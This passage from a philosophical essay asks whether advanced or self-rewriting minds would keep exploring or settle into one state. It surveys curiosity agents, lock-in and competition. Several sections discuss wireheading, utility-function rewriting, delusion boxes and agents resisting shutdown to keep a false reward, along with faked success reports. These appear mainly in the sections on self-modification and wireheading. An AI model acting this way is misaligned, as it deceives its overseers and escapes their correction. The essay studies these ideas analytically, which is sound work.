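A changing world can make exploration worthwhile again. Suppose the untried option in the first problem paid 0 when the mind tried it, but at each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting to pay 1 from then on. The longer the mind waits, the more likely the option is to have improved. With $g=0.9$, the mind should try the option again after about 150 steps, and keep checking at that interval until it finds the improvement.

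New options have a similar effect if each discovery makes better options possible, as scientific discoveries often do. At technological maturity, few such options would remain to be discovered.

Rivals can also give a mind a reason to explore. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* points out that as rabbits get better at evading foxes, foxes get better at hunting rabbits, so neither can stop improving. Vendrov draws on experiments by the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley to ask whether agents with fixed goals would reliably lose to searches that simply pursue novelty. One reply is that those experiments used search processes that couldn't plan far ahead, and that an agent seeking power would seek novelty anyway, because learning tends to increase its power. This supports Tyler as long as there are rivals to worry about, but a secure mind with none would lose that reason to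 explore.

A mind that discounts the future very little may also start exploring again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines an effective horizon as the number of steps that contain all but a small share of the weight a mind gives to the future. If that share is 1 per cent, the horizon is 44 steps for $g=0.9$ and 459 for $g=0.99$, however old the mind is. But if the weight on step $t$ is $1/t^2$, the horizon is about 99 times the mind's age. Such a mind looks further ahead as it gets older, so it will eventually return to gambles it once rejected. In the slot-machine example, it would keep going back to a good machine until the machine paid.

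A mind that cared only about its average reward over an endless life could explore forever and lose almost nothing. The thesis mentions a rule that comes close to the best results in the long run, which is to explore at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ and otherwise exploit. A mind following this rule would explore about 14 times in its first million steps, but only about seven times in the next 999 million. It would go on exploring forever, but so rarely that an observer might well think it had stopped.

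Exploration may also continue without changing anyone's experience. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who keep replaying the most exciting level of the best video game they know while machines without consciousness look for a better game. A population can also explore without any curious members. A reader's comment on *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* describes a fleet of robots in which each robot acts fanatically on one theory of the world and the others learn from its success or failure.

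The same commenter argues that curiosity is worthwhile only if the world is unpredictable, but not so unpredictable that nobody can learn from it. The learner must also be able to remember and use what it discovers, and must live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy a grown cat's skills into its brain, but a robot cat could start with the skills of every robot cat before it. A post-singularity mind would live long enough to benefit from curiosity, but it might have few useful things left to find out.

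### Minds that want to learn

A mind might also value learning for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. Whether it would then go on learning for ever depends on what it counts as learning.

Schmidhuber describes an agent that stores everything it experiences and looks for shorter ways to encode it. Any regularity makes a shorter code possible, as the law of gravity does for a long record of falling apples. The agent's reward is its compression progress, the number of bits it saves. Schmidhuber uses the same idea to distinguish beauty from interest. Data are beautiful to an observer who can encode them briefly, and interesting while the code is still getting shorter. If $B$ measures how beautiful the data are to the observer, their interest $I$ is proportional to the rate at which $B$ grows:

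$$I\propto\frac{dB}{dt}.$$

Suppose a mind has recorded a thousand binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Before it notices the pattern, it needs 1,000 bits to store them. Afterwards it might need only 20, enough for an instruction to write "01" five hundred times. It has saved 980 bits, which is its compression progress, and it can save at most 20 more from these digits. In general, a record of $n$ bits can never yield more than $n$ bits of progress. A mind whose main aim was compression progress would therefore need an endless supply of new data containing patterns it hadn't yet found.

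Laurent Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely and in the best possible way. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he explains that this agent doesn't have to choose between exploration and exploitation, because exploring is how it gets what it wants. It also can't easily cheat. An agent that wants rewards might take control of its own reward signal, but an agent that wants knowledge learns nothing from a message it wrote itself. (An autopotent mind might get round this by writing the message and then forgetting it.)

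### The limit on what a mind can expect to learn

Even a purely curious mind can run out of things to learn about its world. Suppose it begins with a list of hypotheses and gives hypothesis $i$ a probability of $w_i$. These probabilities are its prior, and its uncertainty is the prior's entropy,

$$H=\sum_i w_i\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

If 1,024 hypotheses are equally likely, the entropy is 10 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the true one by halving the list each time.

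Information gain measures how far an observation shifts the mind's probabilities. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, prove that these gains add up over time, on average. They also show that the expected gain from an action equals the mutual information between the truth and what the mind is about to observe, which is the amount by which the observation should reduce its uncertainty. Over a whole life, therefore,

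$$\text{expected total gain}=H_{\text{start}}-E[H_{\text{end}}]\leq H_{\text{start}}.$$

The inequality holds because uncertainty can't fall below zero. A mind that begins with 10 bits of uncertainty can expect at most 1,000 steps at which it stands to gain at least 0.01 bits. Clever experiments let it learn sooner but can't raise the limit.

*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves a related result for a mind that predicts a sequence without influencing it. If the prior's entropy is finite and the true hypothesis is among those the mind considers, the information it expects to gain from its next observation falls to zero with probability 1. $H$ limits only the average total across all the worlds the mind considers possible, so the total can be higher in a particular world. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the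 theorem still keeps the expected total below 570 bits, whichever hypothesis is true.

If the prior's entropy is infinite, curiosity might last forever but still fade. A coin's bias could have any of infinitely many values, and Sun and colleagues note that the total amount a mind can expect to learn about it grows without limit, as the logarithm of the number of flips. Each doubling of the number of flips adds only about half a bit, so the mind soon learns almost nothing from each new flip.

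They also describe a world in which curiosity wouldn't fade. It contains an endless row of slot machines, and the $n$th machine has $n$ possible outcomes with unknown odds. A mind learns about 9 bits from the first pull of the thousandth machine and about 19 from the first pull of the millionth. By moving along the row, it can always learn more than it did before. But it learns only the arbitrary odds of one machine after another. Information gain measures only how much the mind learns, so it can't distinguish such facts from deep insights.

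The limit also assumes that the mind sees everything that follows from what it already knows. Such a reasoner would have nothing to learn from mathematics, because it would already know every theorem provable from its axioms. A real mind, however large, would have to work the theorems out. It could therefore finish learning about its physical surroundings and still have Busy Beaver problems to solve, although the number worth solving depends on the size of Fun Space.

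### Fixation on noise

Random events could supply new facts for ever, but a mind that valued such facts would be easy to trap. Orseau says his first agent worked only in deterministic worlds. In a world with randomness, it might treat noise as information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

Leike and Hutter distinguish entropy-seeking agents, which look for observations they can't predict, from information-seeking agents, which look for observations that will change their beliefs about how the world works. If $O$ is the next observation and $\theta$ is the true hypothesis, the unpredictability of $O$ has two parts:

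$$H(O)=I(O;\theta)+H(O\mid\theta).$$

A mind's uncertainty about an observation has two parts, which are what the mind can learn about the world from it and the noise that would remain even if the mind knew the true hypothesis. An entropy-seeking agent seeks both, while an information-seeking agent seeks only the first. In a deterministic world there is no noise, so the two agents want the same thing. They differ when watching a screen of pure static with a million black-or-white pixels. The entropy-seeking agent gets a million bits per frame forever, but an information-seeking agent that already knows it is static gains nothing.

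In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter prove that their later, information-seeking agent doesn't count noise as information. Orseau also expects that it wouldn't concentrate on one source for too long, and would sometimes explore elsewhere before coming back.

Schmidhuber's agent should get bored with static too, because it can't find a shorter code for the data. But no general method can find the shortest description of every set of data, so the agent can't always be sure it hasn't missed a pattern. It has to decide when to give up, like the player at the slot machine, and it might give up on something that only looked like noise.

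### The dark room

A mind that disliked surprise could have the opposite problem. Schmidhuber points out that an agent in the dark soon has completely predictable visual experiences. An agent that wanted only to predict its experiences correctly might stay there for ever, but his would find the dark as boring as the static, since neither allows further compression. Orseau raises a similar possibility. If knowledge-seeking meant learning to predict every possible future, an agent could succeed by entering a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did. His agents see no value in this, because they would learn nothing there.

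The problem is best known as an objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that living things act to keep surprise low over the long run. Critics ask why people don't then shut themselves in dark, silent rooms. Friston and his defenders reply that surprise depends on what a given kind of creature expects. People expect to be warm, fed and among other people. Someone who stayed in the dark would soon be cold, hungry and alone, which would be surprising given those expectations. Another reply is that a creature that plans ahead also acts to reduce its uncertainty about its surroundings, so it has a reason to turn on the light.

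The reply about expectations explains why people leave the room, but only by treating expectations as very like desires. An autopotent mind could rewrite itself to expect darkness and silence. If machines then kept it running, nothing in the room would surprise it, and it would have no reason to leave. The reply about uncertainty would give it a reason to look around first, but that reason would weaken as the mind ran out of things to learn.

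## Whether a mind that can rewrite itself would stop

A mind that rewrote itself to expect the dark would have changed its desires to suit its surroundings. It could go further and give itself a desire that anything would satisfy. If every sufficiently capable mind did this, they would all end up doing nothing, and the choice between bliss and exploration would hardly arise. Telmo Menezes, a researcher at the Centre Marc Bloch in Berlin, predicts roughly this outcome for minds that people design. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, describes a gentler way to stop, in which an advanced mind sees through the idea of a self and loses its ambition.

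### Infinity without moving a tile

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, defines intelligence as the ability to maximise a utility function, a rule that gives each state of the world a score. His example is the sliding-blocks puzzle. Eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three grid, a tile next to the gap can slide into it, and the aim is to put the numbers in order. If $S$ is the state of the grid and $n$ is the number of steps so far, the score is

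$$u(S)=\begin{cases}100-n & \text{if the tiles are in order,}\\ -n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Two moves solve the puzzle from Menezes's starting position, so a program that searches through the possible moves can score 98 at best. He then allows another kind of move, in which the program changes the utility function itself. It might replace $u$ with

$$u'(S)=\infty,$$

which gives every arrangement the same unbeatable score. The tiles can stay where they are. Menezes concludes that the program will make this move, do no further work on the puzzle and become inert. He thinks every designed superintelligence will eventually find an equivalent move, whatever its task.

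Designers might try to lock the machine's utility function, but Menezes argues that a superintelligence can, by definition, beat any lock humans can devise, perhaps by editing its own program or manipulating people. He calls the intelligence needed to beat the best human lock the "protection limit". A superintelligence below that limit might do the sort of harm people fear, such as turning the solar system into paperclips, while one above it stops. A better lock would therefore be more dangerous, because the machine would have more time to start an evolutionary process whose products would not stop.

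Menezes makes an exception for evolved minds. Hunger, loneliness and boredom guide human behaviour because they helped our ancestors persist, and evolution eliminates creatures whose drives no longer help them do so. He expects an evolved superintelligence to put its own persistence above everything else and displace humanity.

This exception is narrower than it seems. Natural selection tends to leave individuals who short-circuit their drives, as people do with drugs, with fewer descendants, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Selection may matter a great deal among many minds, but it wouldn't act on an autopotent mind without rivals or offspring, even if that mind's drives had evolved. If Menezes's argument works for designed minds, it should also work for a former human like Egan's Peer.

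### Which function keeps the score

The weak point in the example is the comparison between 98 and infinity. The first number comes from $u$ and the second from $u'$, but the program still has $u$ when it chooses. If the rewrite counts as one step and the tiles stay out of order, the result scores −1 under $u$, so a program that uses its current function will choose the option that scores 98. It will choose the rewrite only if its designers built it to seek a high output from whatever function it has later.

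Suppose a gardener who loves her roses could take a pill that would make her just as happy with dead ones. She knows she would then stop watering them and wouldn't mind. Because she wants living roses now, she has a reason not to take the pill, however happy it would make her.

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He counts this among several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

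*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the same idea "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to keep them. It will still change its intermediate goals when it learns a better way to achieve its final ones. Bostrom thinks this motive is in a sense more basic than survival, because software that can copy itself may not care which copy lasts, as long as something with the same goals does.

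He also describes cases in which an agent would change its final goals. It might make itself care about keeping its promises for their own sake so that others would trust it, or change its goals to satisfy other agents' preferences about them. It might also have wishes about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. Finally, it might drop part of its utility function if storing that part took more resources than its likely usefulness justified. A mind in a solved world might drop its fear of famine for that reason, but the same reasoning would never lead it to drop an interest that still affected its choices.

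At the lathe, Peer wants to make two hundred thousand table legs. If that were all he wanted, he would have reason to switch off the exoself before it gave him another passion. He seems to leave it running because he has an older, stronger wish for his passions to keep changing. A mind that judges by its present values can therefore still acquire new ones, if the change serves something it already cares about.

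Goal preservation doesn't show that a mind would keep exploring, either. A mind that valued only its own pleasure could choose endless bliss without going against its present values, while a mind that valued discovery would refuse. Menezes expects both to stop, but if they judge by their present values, only the pleasure-seeker would, because it would have what it always wanted.

### Three ways of judging a rewrite

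Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) work this out mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At every step in their model, an agent acts on the world and chooses its utility function for the next step. Each function gives a score between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later scores by a constant factor $\gamma$ per step.

Let $h_k$ be everything that has happened up to step $k$, and $u_k$ the function the agent has at that step. A "hedonistic" agent, as Everitt and colleagues use the word, judges each part of the future by the function it will have by then. A "realistic" agent judges the whole future by the function it has now. At the start they maximise the expected values of

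$$\sum_{k\geq1}\gamma^{k-1}u_{k+1}(h_k)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{k\geq1}\gamma^{k-1}u_1(h_k)$$

respectively.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward for playing legally and winning. Because of a bug, typing a certain command changes the agent's utility function to a constant 1. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that playing without the rewrite earns 0.6 a step, for a total of 6. The hedonistic agent values the rewrite at 10, the highest possible total, so it types the command. The realistic agent foresees that it would have no reason to play well after the rewrite. If careless play earned only 0.1 a step under the original utility function, the rewrite would be worth about 1, so the realistic agent keeps playing chess.

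Everitt and colleagues prove that rewriting is always an optimal choice for the hedonistic agent. They also prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will act just as well by the original standard, even though it could change itself in any way at any time. A third, "ignorant" agent predicts its future as though no modification could affect its behaviour. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself and might damage its own circuits.

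The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that changes itself only when the change brings a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and find that their realistic agent still makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties between equally good options.

These theorems answer Menezes if a superintelligence would be realistic, but they don't show that it would be. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they define performance by the original utility function. The hard part is building such an agent, or finding out whether an existing mind is one. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy considers it an unsolved problem to stop self-improving machines from faking their own success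 above a certain level of capability, although he says many people disagree. Menezes is right about hedonistic agents, which are the kind his search tree describes.

### Agents that want the signal

An agent can also cheat without changing its goals by wireheading, which means producing the signal of success without succeeding. A companion paper by Everitt and Hutter, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), models this as a function that converts the true reward into the reward the agent observes. An agent that has tampered with its sensor might observe a reward of 1 whatever happens.

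Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite everything it observes before the observation reaches it. They ask which agents would use it. One that seeks reward will set the reward to its maximum. If $r$ is the average reward it expects from honest work, it will start using the box at the latest when the probability it gives to having one exceeds

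$$\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The threshold is about 67 per cent for $r=0.5$ and about 91 per cent for $r=0.9$. Higher rewards for honest behaviour can thus delay the cheating, but a capable agent that investigates its surroundings will probably become sure enough to cheat eventually.

An agent with a definite goal uses the box too. Ring and Orseau define its goal in terms of what it observes, and each extra step it takes to reach the goal halves the value of success. Suppose ten steps of real action would achieve the goal, while three steps of using the box would produce the same observations. The agent should use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly will use the box to make them predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn from observations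 it has faked.

A goal therefore gives no protection if it concerns only the agent's own inputs. Hibbard proposes defining an agent's utility on its model of the world instead. He argues that such an agent would not delude itself or rewrite its utility function to make itself want to.

Whether a mind that "produces the signal directly" has made a mistake depends on what it wanted the signal for. A would-be novelist who refuses Nozick's experience machine wants more than the experience of writing a novel. A hedonist who plugs in isn't cheating, because he counts the pleasure itself as success.

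### Whether a wireheaded mind would be inert

An agent that has arranged a perfect reward for itself may still have to act to survive. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and change the agent's program, so that the agent can in effect die. In their simple case, the only other program the agent could have is a "simpleton" that always gets zero reward. With the delusion box, the reward-seeker gets the maximum reward at every step while its own program remains in place, so its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive.

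Such an agent can't ignore the world, because something in it might switch the agent off. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker with a delusion box might first look for somewhere safe to use it, for example by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Caution might also lead the agent to stop exploring. They describe an environment that deletes a survival agent's program for one step whenever it tries a certain action. After this has happened enough times, the agent will never try that action again, so it won't discover whether the danger has passed.

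Everitt and colleagues allow for two outcomes when an agent has rewritten its goals. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its false success. In a more benign case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which would happen, but much must depend on what the new utility function covers. The agent has a reason to resist being shut down if its score accumulates only while it is running, but not if the function gives the highest score even to futures in which it no longer exists.

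Even a totally indifferent agent wouldn't necessarily stop acting. When every state of the world scores infinity, so does every course of action, and the agent has no more reason to sit still than to build a bridge. What it does next depends on how its program chooses between equally good options. Menezes's argument needs a default in favour of doing nothing, which he doesn't supply.

A contented mind could still be very active in the outside world. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives a superintelligence some reason to gather resources. Even one that cared only about its home planet could use the matter of distant galaxies to build stronger defences and work out better plans. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep counting them if it had no better use for its resources, because each count would make it slightly more certain. A mind in perfect, unchanging bliss might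 likewise send probes across the universe to make sure nothing ever disturbed it.

A mind that can rewrite itself might also shed abilities it no longer needed. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Intelligence takes resources to maintain, and a mind guarded by reliable machines might decide to rest with less of it.

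### Why an inert mind need not be fulfilled

Like a mind in a terminal state, Menezes's machine does not prefer to leave its condition. But it does not prefer to stay either, since it gives every alternative the same score. It rests because it no longer has preferences, even though it hasn't solved the puzzle it existed to solve, whereas Aquinas's souls in heaven rest because they have what they most wanted.

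The infinite score doesn't make up for this, because a utility function is a rule for ranking options, and a program can follow one without anybody feeling anything. Menezes deliberately leaves conscious experience out of his argument and doesn't claim that the inert machine is enjoying itself. He cautions that his conclusion may fail if conscious beings behave in ways that utility maximisation can't explain.

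If the rewrite also produced great pleasure, a hedonist would count the result as good for the mind, but because of the pleasure rather than the constant utility function. On a desire-based view, it is unclear how much the mind benefits from satisfying a desire that nothing could frustrate. Someone who stops wanting to see her children and wants only that something exists will never be disappointed, but few people would say she got what she wanted out of life.

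### Shanahan's path beyond the self

Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, gives a different reason why an advanced mind might lose interest in going further. ("Satori" is the Zen term for awakening.) He thinks human thought is limited by a built-in conviction that the self and the world are deeply divided, and that an AI without our biological heritage might overcome this limitation.

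Infants and many animals, he says, can't distinguish how things seem from how they are. A creature that can is "pre-reflective". It can form hypotheses, test them and discover that it was wrong, and it already plans for its future and fears its own extinction. It becomes "reflective" when it asks Descartes's question of whether everything it experiences might be an illusion. Only its own thinking then seems certain, so it comes to see itself as a self-contained subject cut off from the world, and it is left with problems about mind and body that no experiment can settle.

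The "post-reflective" condition comes after a long struggle with those problems. Shanahan finds it in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who tried to change people's attitude to metaphysical questions more than to answer them. Shanahan also cites a Zen exercise in which a man hangs from a branch by his teeth while a passer-by below asks him a fundamental question. If he says nothing, he evades the question, and if he answers, he falls. A post-reflective mind would no longer feel caught in this dilemma. It would treat "What is the self?" as a question with no deep fact behind it, and would stop worrying whether it would survive being copied or merged.

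Shanahan thinks few if any humans have reached this condition, because we evolved to protect ourselves and our offspring. He expects artificial minds to find it easier, and explains why by adapting a thought experiment from the philosopher John Campbell. In it, creatures regularly split and merge, passing on their memories each time, but stay whole long enough to complete a train of thought. They could investigate the world together and even wonder whether it was an illusion. But they would have little use for "I think, therefore I am", and might settle for "there is thought". Software can copy and join memories far more easily than animals can, so a society of AIs might live this way.

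Shanahan sees no reason to expect a post-reflective mind to want to reproduce or improve itself. If every AI of superior design were post-reflective, AI might advance one step beyond humans and go no further, because no such AI would want to build a successor. He adds in a footnote that post-reflective beings might not bother to colonise other worlds, which could help explain why we see no sign of such beings.

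He also suggests that this may be the only path open to any possible mind. Creative intelligence, in his view, probably needs a vast number of parallel processes united behind a single purpose. Something can frustrate that purpose or threaten that unity, so it is natural to describe the whole as conscious and able to suffer. A reflective mind that suffers can hope to be free of suffering altogether, and it will try to reach the post-reflective condition if it understands what that condition is like.

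### Enlightenment and orthogonality

This faces an obvious challenge from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates the point with Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about future pain in the normal way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

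One argument for the thesis comes from David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a mind could learn the truth about the self and still want what it wanted before. Bostrom adds that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because a strong enough standing desire could override any motive that a belief supplied. He grants some exceptions, such as that a very simple mind couldn't hold very complicated goals, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also warns against assuming that a superintelligence would care about spiritual enlightenment or contemplation, or would give up acquiring things.

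Shanahan considers a similar warning from Yudkowsky, that the space of possible minds is far larger and stranger than people suppose. He replies that there may be fewer possibilities than there appear to be, because only certain mechanisms can support creative thought. This is partly fair, since Bostrom's thesis is mainly about what is logically possible, and many logically possible minds may be impossible to build. But Shanahan offers little evidence for this particular restriction. It is also a large step from having a purpose that can be thwarted to being able to suffer. A chess program's opponent thwarts its purpose all the time, which gives little reason to think the program suffers. A mind that did suffer, and could edit itself, might also remove the suffering and leave its view of the self unchanged.

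His conclusion also depends partly on how he defines a superior mind. He counts attachment to a metaphysical self as a design defect, so a machine that outwitted all of humanity while firmly believing in its own self would not qualify. He accepts that any number of powerful and destructive AIs might stay at the earlier stages forever. Those machines matter as much as the enlightened ones to the question of what the most capable minds would do.

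Bostrom and Shanahan also draw opposite conclusions from very similar creatures. Bostrom imagines software agents that swap memories, download skills and remake their personalities, until the population is more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He infers that we should keep track of such a population's goals, since they would persist as individuals came and went. Shanahan infers that a population without lasting selves would lose its drive to expand. But a being can lose interest in itself without losing interest in everything else. An AI that cared only about paperclips might have no attachment to itself and would still want more paperclips. A selfless mind that cared about the suffering of others could have a strong reason to improve itself and spread, much as the Buddha had a reason to teach.

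Shanahan says his aim is to open up neglected territory, not to make empirical predictions. He points out that AI could become post-reflective at a merely human level, or only after several generations of improvement. He describes the post-reflective condition as, in one sense, a return to everyday life, not as a trance. A mind with no wish to become greater could therefore still spend its days on a variety of ordinary things.

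### What present systems do when left to run

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, for its language model Claude Opus 4. Researchers had let two copies of the model talk freely and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90 to 100 per cent of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. Most went on to discuss cosmic unity, often using Sanskrit, emojis or silence in the form of blank space. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests in which the model had an assigned task. But when the copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before any apparent bliss.

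*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes a related effect in individual GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The models gave similar reports of experience when prompts kept directing their attention to their own processing.

Later models behave differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of tests with 200 conversations per model, lists "performativity" as the most common topic for Claude Opus 4.6, at about 46 per cent. *Section 7* of the same summary reports that uncertainty was the most common focus of conversations between copies of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, at 50 per cent. Of these conversations, 55 per cent ended in coherent "meta-loops" instead of bliss.

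Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern with games of Chinese whispers played with AI art, in which the pictures usually converge on the same kind of racial caricature.

This is weak evidence about a post-singularity mind. Feeding a system its own output can magnify a slight bias, so convergence need not reflect a preference. The most common topic differs between models, which suggests it depends on training. Talk of bliss doesn't establish that anything feels blissful. And none of these systems had understood most things, rewritten its desires and then chosen to stay in one state.

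## Whether a single final state would last

A mind that permanently chose one state could still lose it through accident, interference or its own later thoughts. A civilisation that settled into one state would face the same dangers, along with disagreement among its members. Writers on the long-term future usually discuss this as "lock-in", and most of them mean the lock-in of values rather than experiences.

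### Fixed values and unchanging lives

*What is lock in* includes a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel that starts from Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. If that agency is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do almost any work people can do, and its values never change, Riedel counts those values as locked in.

Life under such a singleton could still be full of variety. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill imagines that a society might lock in values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023).

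A mind can also live a static life while its values remain open to change. It might spend a million years contemplating one thing but reconsider that choice every thousand years, using standards it was willing to revise. An observer might find it hard to tell this mind from one that could never stop.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that lock-in shouldn't depend on whether anyone *can* leave, because people in power might be able to change society but never do it. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was real uncertainty about its long-run outcome beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Lock-in is then a matter of degree, and a mind in a terminal state would be locked in to the extent that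 it was unlikely to leave, even if it could leave at any moment.

### How goals could outlast their owners

So far, everyone who wanted to control the distant future has died and left it to successors with different values. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could remove this limit. In MacAskill's summary of the argument, a dominant power wants to enforce a constitution for ever. It would build an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and put it in charge of the police and the army. It would keep copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. The working AGIs might change as they learned, so the power would sometimes reload the original to check on them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means.

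Copying errors would not be much of an obstacle to a lasting final state. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future* mentions digital error correction. For example, suppose a machine keeps three copies of each bit and regularly corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million checks. With eleven copies, it will be wrong less than once in a million billion checks.

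Checking the goals of an AGI that has learned a lot is much harder than checking bits. The reloaded original has the right goals but knows only what it knew when its makers stored it. If its successors have made discoveries that it can't follow, it can't judge their work. It could study those discoveries first, but then it would have changed too, and something else would have to check it.

Individuals could also preserve their values. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime could design its citizens to approve of it, and then would not need to watch them. A believer who could edit his own mind might make his faith immune to evidence, or adopt a wish that includes keeping it, such as the wish to obey a certain teacher and to go on wanting to. An autopotent mind could protect its wish for bliss in the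 same way.

A final state might also last because a settled order would face fewer disturbances. At technological maturity, no new invention could upset it, and superintelligent advisers could foresee most accidents. Rivals would be no threat if one power ruled everything, or if defence were so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anybody else. MacAskill thinks star systems might be this easy to defend, in which case their first owners could keep them indefinitely. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so the first division of them could matter enormously. But that division would fix only who owned what, so the inhabitants of one star system might remain in a single state of bliss for ever while those of another kept seeking new experience.

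Societies have shown little sign of settling down. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and still ends up in one slot. But the ball stops because friction slows it, so the comparison helps only if the forces that have kept societies changing would also weaken. Holden Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists the case for it among the weakest points of his own series of essays on AI and the future, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

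### From ten years to a billion

MacAskill expects short periods of control to grow into long ones, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government's leaders might secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure it for forty more.

After 27 such periods, the leaders would have ruled for more than a billion years. But if each period had a 10 per cent chance of failure, only about 6 per cent of such governments would get that far, because $0.9^{27}$ is about 0.06. Doubling the length of each period is therefore not enough, and the chance of failure must also fall. If it started at 10 per cent and halved each time, the chance of never failing would be

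$$(1-0.1)\left(1-\frac{0.1}{2}\right)\left(1-\frac{0.1}{4}\right)\cdots\approx 0.81.$$

Since each period is twice as long as the last, this means cutting the risk per year by three-quarters every time. A government might manage that, but only while it kept discovering better ways to protect itself.

### Boyden's fixed point

A society could also settle without anyone planning it. Boyden (2009), in *The Singularity and the Fixed Point*, points out that a singularity depends on repeating one step, in which a machine invents a more intelligent machine. Repeating a step can also lead to a fixed point, a value that the step leaves unchanged. If you type any number into a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, you will end up at about 0.739.

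Boyden, a neuroscientist at MIT, thinks a society could reach a fixed point by inventing ever more absorbing technologies. Addictions show that a substitute can hijack a motive, and entertainment that holds people's attention also reduces their effect on the world. He imagines a peaceful and extremely boring society of people who watch videos forever. Intelligence alone would not prevent this, because a very intelligent being might reflect that the sun will burn out anyway and decide to play video games. He suggests that this outcome could explain why we haven't found extraterrestrial life. He wants designers to give machines motivation that each generation would pass on to the next.

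Not every fixed point is stable, though. Squaring 1 gives 1, but if you start at 1.01 or 0.99 and keep squaring, you move further and further from 1. Boyden's society would also be unstable if a few people disliked the entertainment, had children who disliked it too, and could use the resources that everybody else neglected. Their descendants would eventually outnumber the viewers. His argument therefore needs a technology that absorbs practically everyone, or something that stops the exceptions from multiplying. Similarly, a single civilisation that didn't settle into this state could be enough to undermine his explanation of why we detect no alien civilisations.

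### Competition and selection

Assadi, who wrote his paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition leads the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so the farmers won most of the fights over territory. A civilisation that used its energy to keep its minds contented could similarly lose to neighbours that used theirs to expand.

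Competition wouldn't favour minds that seek new experience either. Assadi describes a race through space in which those who use resources for anything except copying themselves and claiming more territory gradually lose out. By this standard, a mind that composes operas wastes as much energy as one in unchanging bliss. If technology also stopped improving, the same few practices might remain the most competitive for ever. The world would then have reached a final state that nobody had chosen. There might also be nobody to enjoy it, since in an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose the ability to have experiences because consciousness doesn't help them compete.

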